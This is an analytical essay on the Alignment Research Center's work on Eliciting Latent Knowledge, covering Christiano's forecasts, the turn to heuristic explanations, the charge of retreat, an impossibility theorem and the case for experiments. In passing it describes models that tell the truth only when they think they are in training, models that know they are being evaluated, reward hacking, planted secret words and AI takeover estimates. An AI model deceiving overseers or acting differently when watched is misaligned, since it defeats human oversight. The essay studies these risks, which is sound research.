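Christiano separately gave a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. The picture did change, since the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the approaches in the ELK report as alternatives ARC no longer pursues, and only some as related to heuristic explanations. But a change of direction isn't necessarily major progress, and the 2022 paper mostly posed an open problem. Christiano's forecast looks sensible if no major progress occurred and too cautious if the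 change of direction counts, though a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right.

He put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at 50 per cent and set no deadline. Only a working strategy or a proof of impossibility could settle the question, and neither exists.

Christiano and colleagues also expected rapid incremental progress to continue, and thought that if they got stuck, their situation would look very different from the one in 2021. ARC's situation does look very different now. It has good estimates for random networks but doesn't yet know how to produce them for trained ones.

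### The case for explanations

Christiano thinks ARC is now working on the underlying problem. In *Returning to ARC*, he imagines giving GPT-5.6 mathematics problems drawn at random from a simple distribution. Anyone can measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. If ARC could make that prediction, it could also predict when the model would stop behaving well, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. On this view, a better penalty on reporters would have addressed only one consequence of not understanding how models work.

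Besides the belief that all computational phenomena have good explanations, ARC's plan depends on a riskier bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. ARC needs this to be true if it is to explain networks about as fast as developers train them, and Christiano gives it less than even odds. Overall, he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. (This isn't a revision of the 50 per cent from 2021, which was the chance that a worst-case solution exists at all.)

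He still thinks ARC is a good bet, because he sees a 20–30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he thinks ARC has the most promising single backup plan. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent.

Whether the change of direction was reasonable also depends on which problem ARC was trying to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Descartes's theory that a fluid carries the planets round the sun. The theory was a fairly reasonable way to explain planetary motion in a Copernican system. It looks much more reasonable once we know that Descartes also wanted to avoid contradicting the Church's teaching that the earth doesn't move, since he could say that the earth is at rest relative to the fluid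 around it. Similarly, dropping the reporter looks like a defeat if ARC's aim was to get answers from an AI, but it looks more sensible if the aim was to prevent powerful AIs from deceiving people, which Christiano had described as his goal before the ELK report.

### The charge of retreat

The opposing view is that ARC gave up a question on which it could clearly fail. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered it a major strength of their method that they very rarely ended up in philosophical arguments about whether a strategy "really solves the problem", because they worked only with strategies and counterexamples that they believed they could make precise. They also warned that comparing the reasons why two reporters are consistent, which is the idea ARC kept, would probably lead to philosophical problems that alignment researchers had worked on for years.

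The discussion of Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is the best evidence for this view. While ARC was still willing to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, it could have answered any failure by saying there was nothing to explain. An ARC researcher told Matolcsi that, in his personal opinion, the best case for the agenda rested on the limited goal of a formal theory of explanations, not on the big-picture plan.

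When Matolcsi asked what such a theory could do without solving the problem of empirical regularities, the researcher could offer only one potential application. It required formal definitions of the inputs and the catastrophe, and he didn't find it especially compelling. A goal this flexible is hard to fail at, because many different results could count as useful.

Matolcsi still thinks there is a decent chance that ARC's researchers will come up with a neat empirical technique along the way, even if it isn't very principled and definitely doesn't solve the whole alignment problem.

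The long reply from 2026 largely accepts the criticism of the earlier position. It calls ARC's current answers less ambiguous and more falsifiable than those of 2025, and welcomes this as a way of "either succeeding or failing faster". In *Returning to ARC*, written in the summer of 2026, Christiano says that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within six to twelve months. The evidence could therefore arrive in the first half of 2027 or soon afterwards.

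The charge of retreat was therefore fairer in 2025 than it is now. But even if ARC learned to explain networks, it would still need a method for using the explanations to make the networks safe. Christiano says ARC hasn't spent much time recently on how explanations would help define a better training objective, because he thinks the main bottleneck is finding explanations at all.

### Whether the worst case is impossible

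Xu and Christiano both took seriously the possibility that no worst-case solution exists. Friedl and colleagues have proved part of this, but less than their paper's title suggests, because their theorem covers only strategies that depend on the AI's behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues had already concluded informally that such strategies aren't enough, so they turned from better labels to penalties on how a reporter computes its answers. The theorem therefore supports the first half of the ELK report's argument but leaves open whether a penalty could work.

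Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out ontology identification. This assumption makes the developers' task easier, so it strengthens the impossibility result. But because of it, the theorem can't explain why unfamiliar concepts make ELK hard. The theorem falls well short of the general account of impossibility that Christiano named as his second victory condition.

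A broader theorem, covering methods that examine a network's internals, might still leave many useful methods. Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through every possible set of cities, and most computer scientists believe none exists, yet programs have found the shortest route for some sets of thousands of cities. Similarly, a method for ELK could work for every network that developers actually train, even if it fails for some conceivable predictor.

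### Theory or experiments

Some people had practical reasons to doubt the worst-case approach from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues describe two groups of optimists. One expected simple training to produce honest answers even from very intelligent AIs. The other expected ELK to become a problem eventually, but thought that developers could first rely on weaker AIs, whose work people can check piece by piece, to help solve alignment. Neither group needed a solution for every possible predictor.

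The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". In return, the method lets researchers consider many ideas quickly.

The commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* who complained about a contorted search for solutions also suggested an experiment. Researchers would take a network trained by imitation, locate the concepts that affect its decisions, then train it with rewards and see which concepts the rewards strengthen. This could help show when a network comes to care about diamonds and when it comes to care about the reward process. Nobody can learn that from a story in which the bad outcome is merely possible.

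Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that models were then too weak to test some of the problems that worried them. Models have since improved greatly, and Christiano now says that they are fully aware when people evaluate them. Researchers can therefore study more of the relevant behaviour, but a model may behave differently because it knows it is in an experiment.

Christiano's own view has moved towards experiments. He thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that the large majority of alignment research should now aim at it. He defends ARC's work as part of a smaller effort to find fundamentally new methods, but he doubts that researchers will get ideas for these by watching current methods fail. He thinks a model that would try to take over a government needn't differ in any interesting way from one that hacks the AI platform Hugging Face to get a reward, and could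 just be smarter.

Experiments haven't produced a reliable solution either. Cywiński and colleagues planted a single secret word in a model, and even in this simple setting none of their methods came close to perfect accuracy. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that there were many successful alignment techniques to build on. As far as the commenter could tell, recent security incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, although their developers had invested very differently in alignment.

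Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano explained that existing methods "break down" when nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He also thought people could push these methods much harder than they do, and called this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. If existing methods could work but developers are likely to apply them badly, researchers might do more good by improving how developers apply them.

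### Results that would separate the positions

Whether ELK has become less important depends partly on how one describes ARC's change of direction. Under the rules of Manifold's play-money forecasting question *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, ELK no longer counts as a major problem if researchers identify a substantially simpler part of it as the crux of alignment and shift their efforts there. But it still counts if a more general problem absorbs it and solving that problem would solve most of ELK. ARC's turn to explanations looks more like the second case. ELK also still counts if it turns out to be easy in some current models but there is no strong reason to expect the same of much more powerful ones. At one point, traders gave a 74 per cent chance that ELK would still be a major problem on the closing date.

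An estimate for a trained network would do most to settle the dispute about explanations. If ARC beats sampling on networks that have learned purely computational tasks, it will have made a bold prediction that came true, as a progressive programme should. If it fails and abandons the approach, its critics will have been right to doubt the idea, but ARC will have shown that the idea could fail. If it fails and then finds a reason why those networks shouldn't have counted, the programme will look much more like a degenerating one.

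None of these results would show whether theory should have given way to experiments. To judge that, researchers need to know whether training on easy questions leads to honest answers on hard ones as models become more capable. The most informative case would be an ordinarily trained model that repeats its labellers' mistakes even though its activations contain the right answer. If such models are common, the breaker's worry was realistic and the ELK report's penalties are worth reconsidering. If they are rare even among very capable models, the worst-case standard probably led ARC to reject methods that would have worked.

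Settling the dispute about impossibility would take a different kind of evidence. Someone would have to find a strategy that works in the worst case and argue convincingly that it has no counterexample, or prove that no such strategy exists even when researchers can examine everything inside the network.
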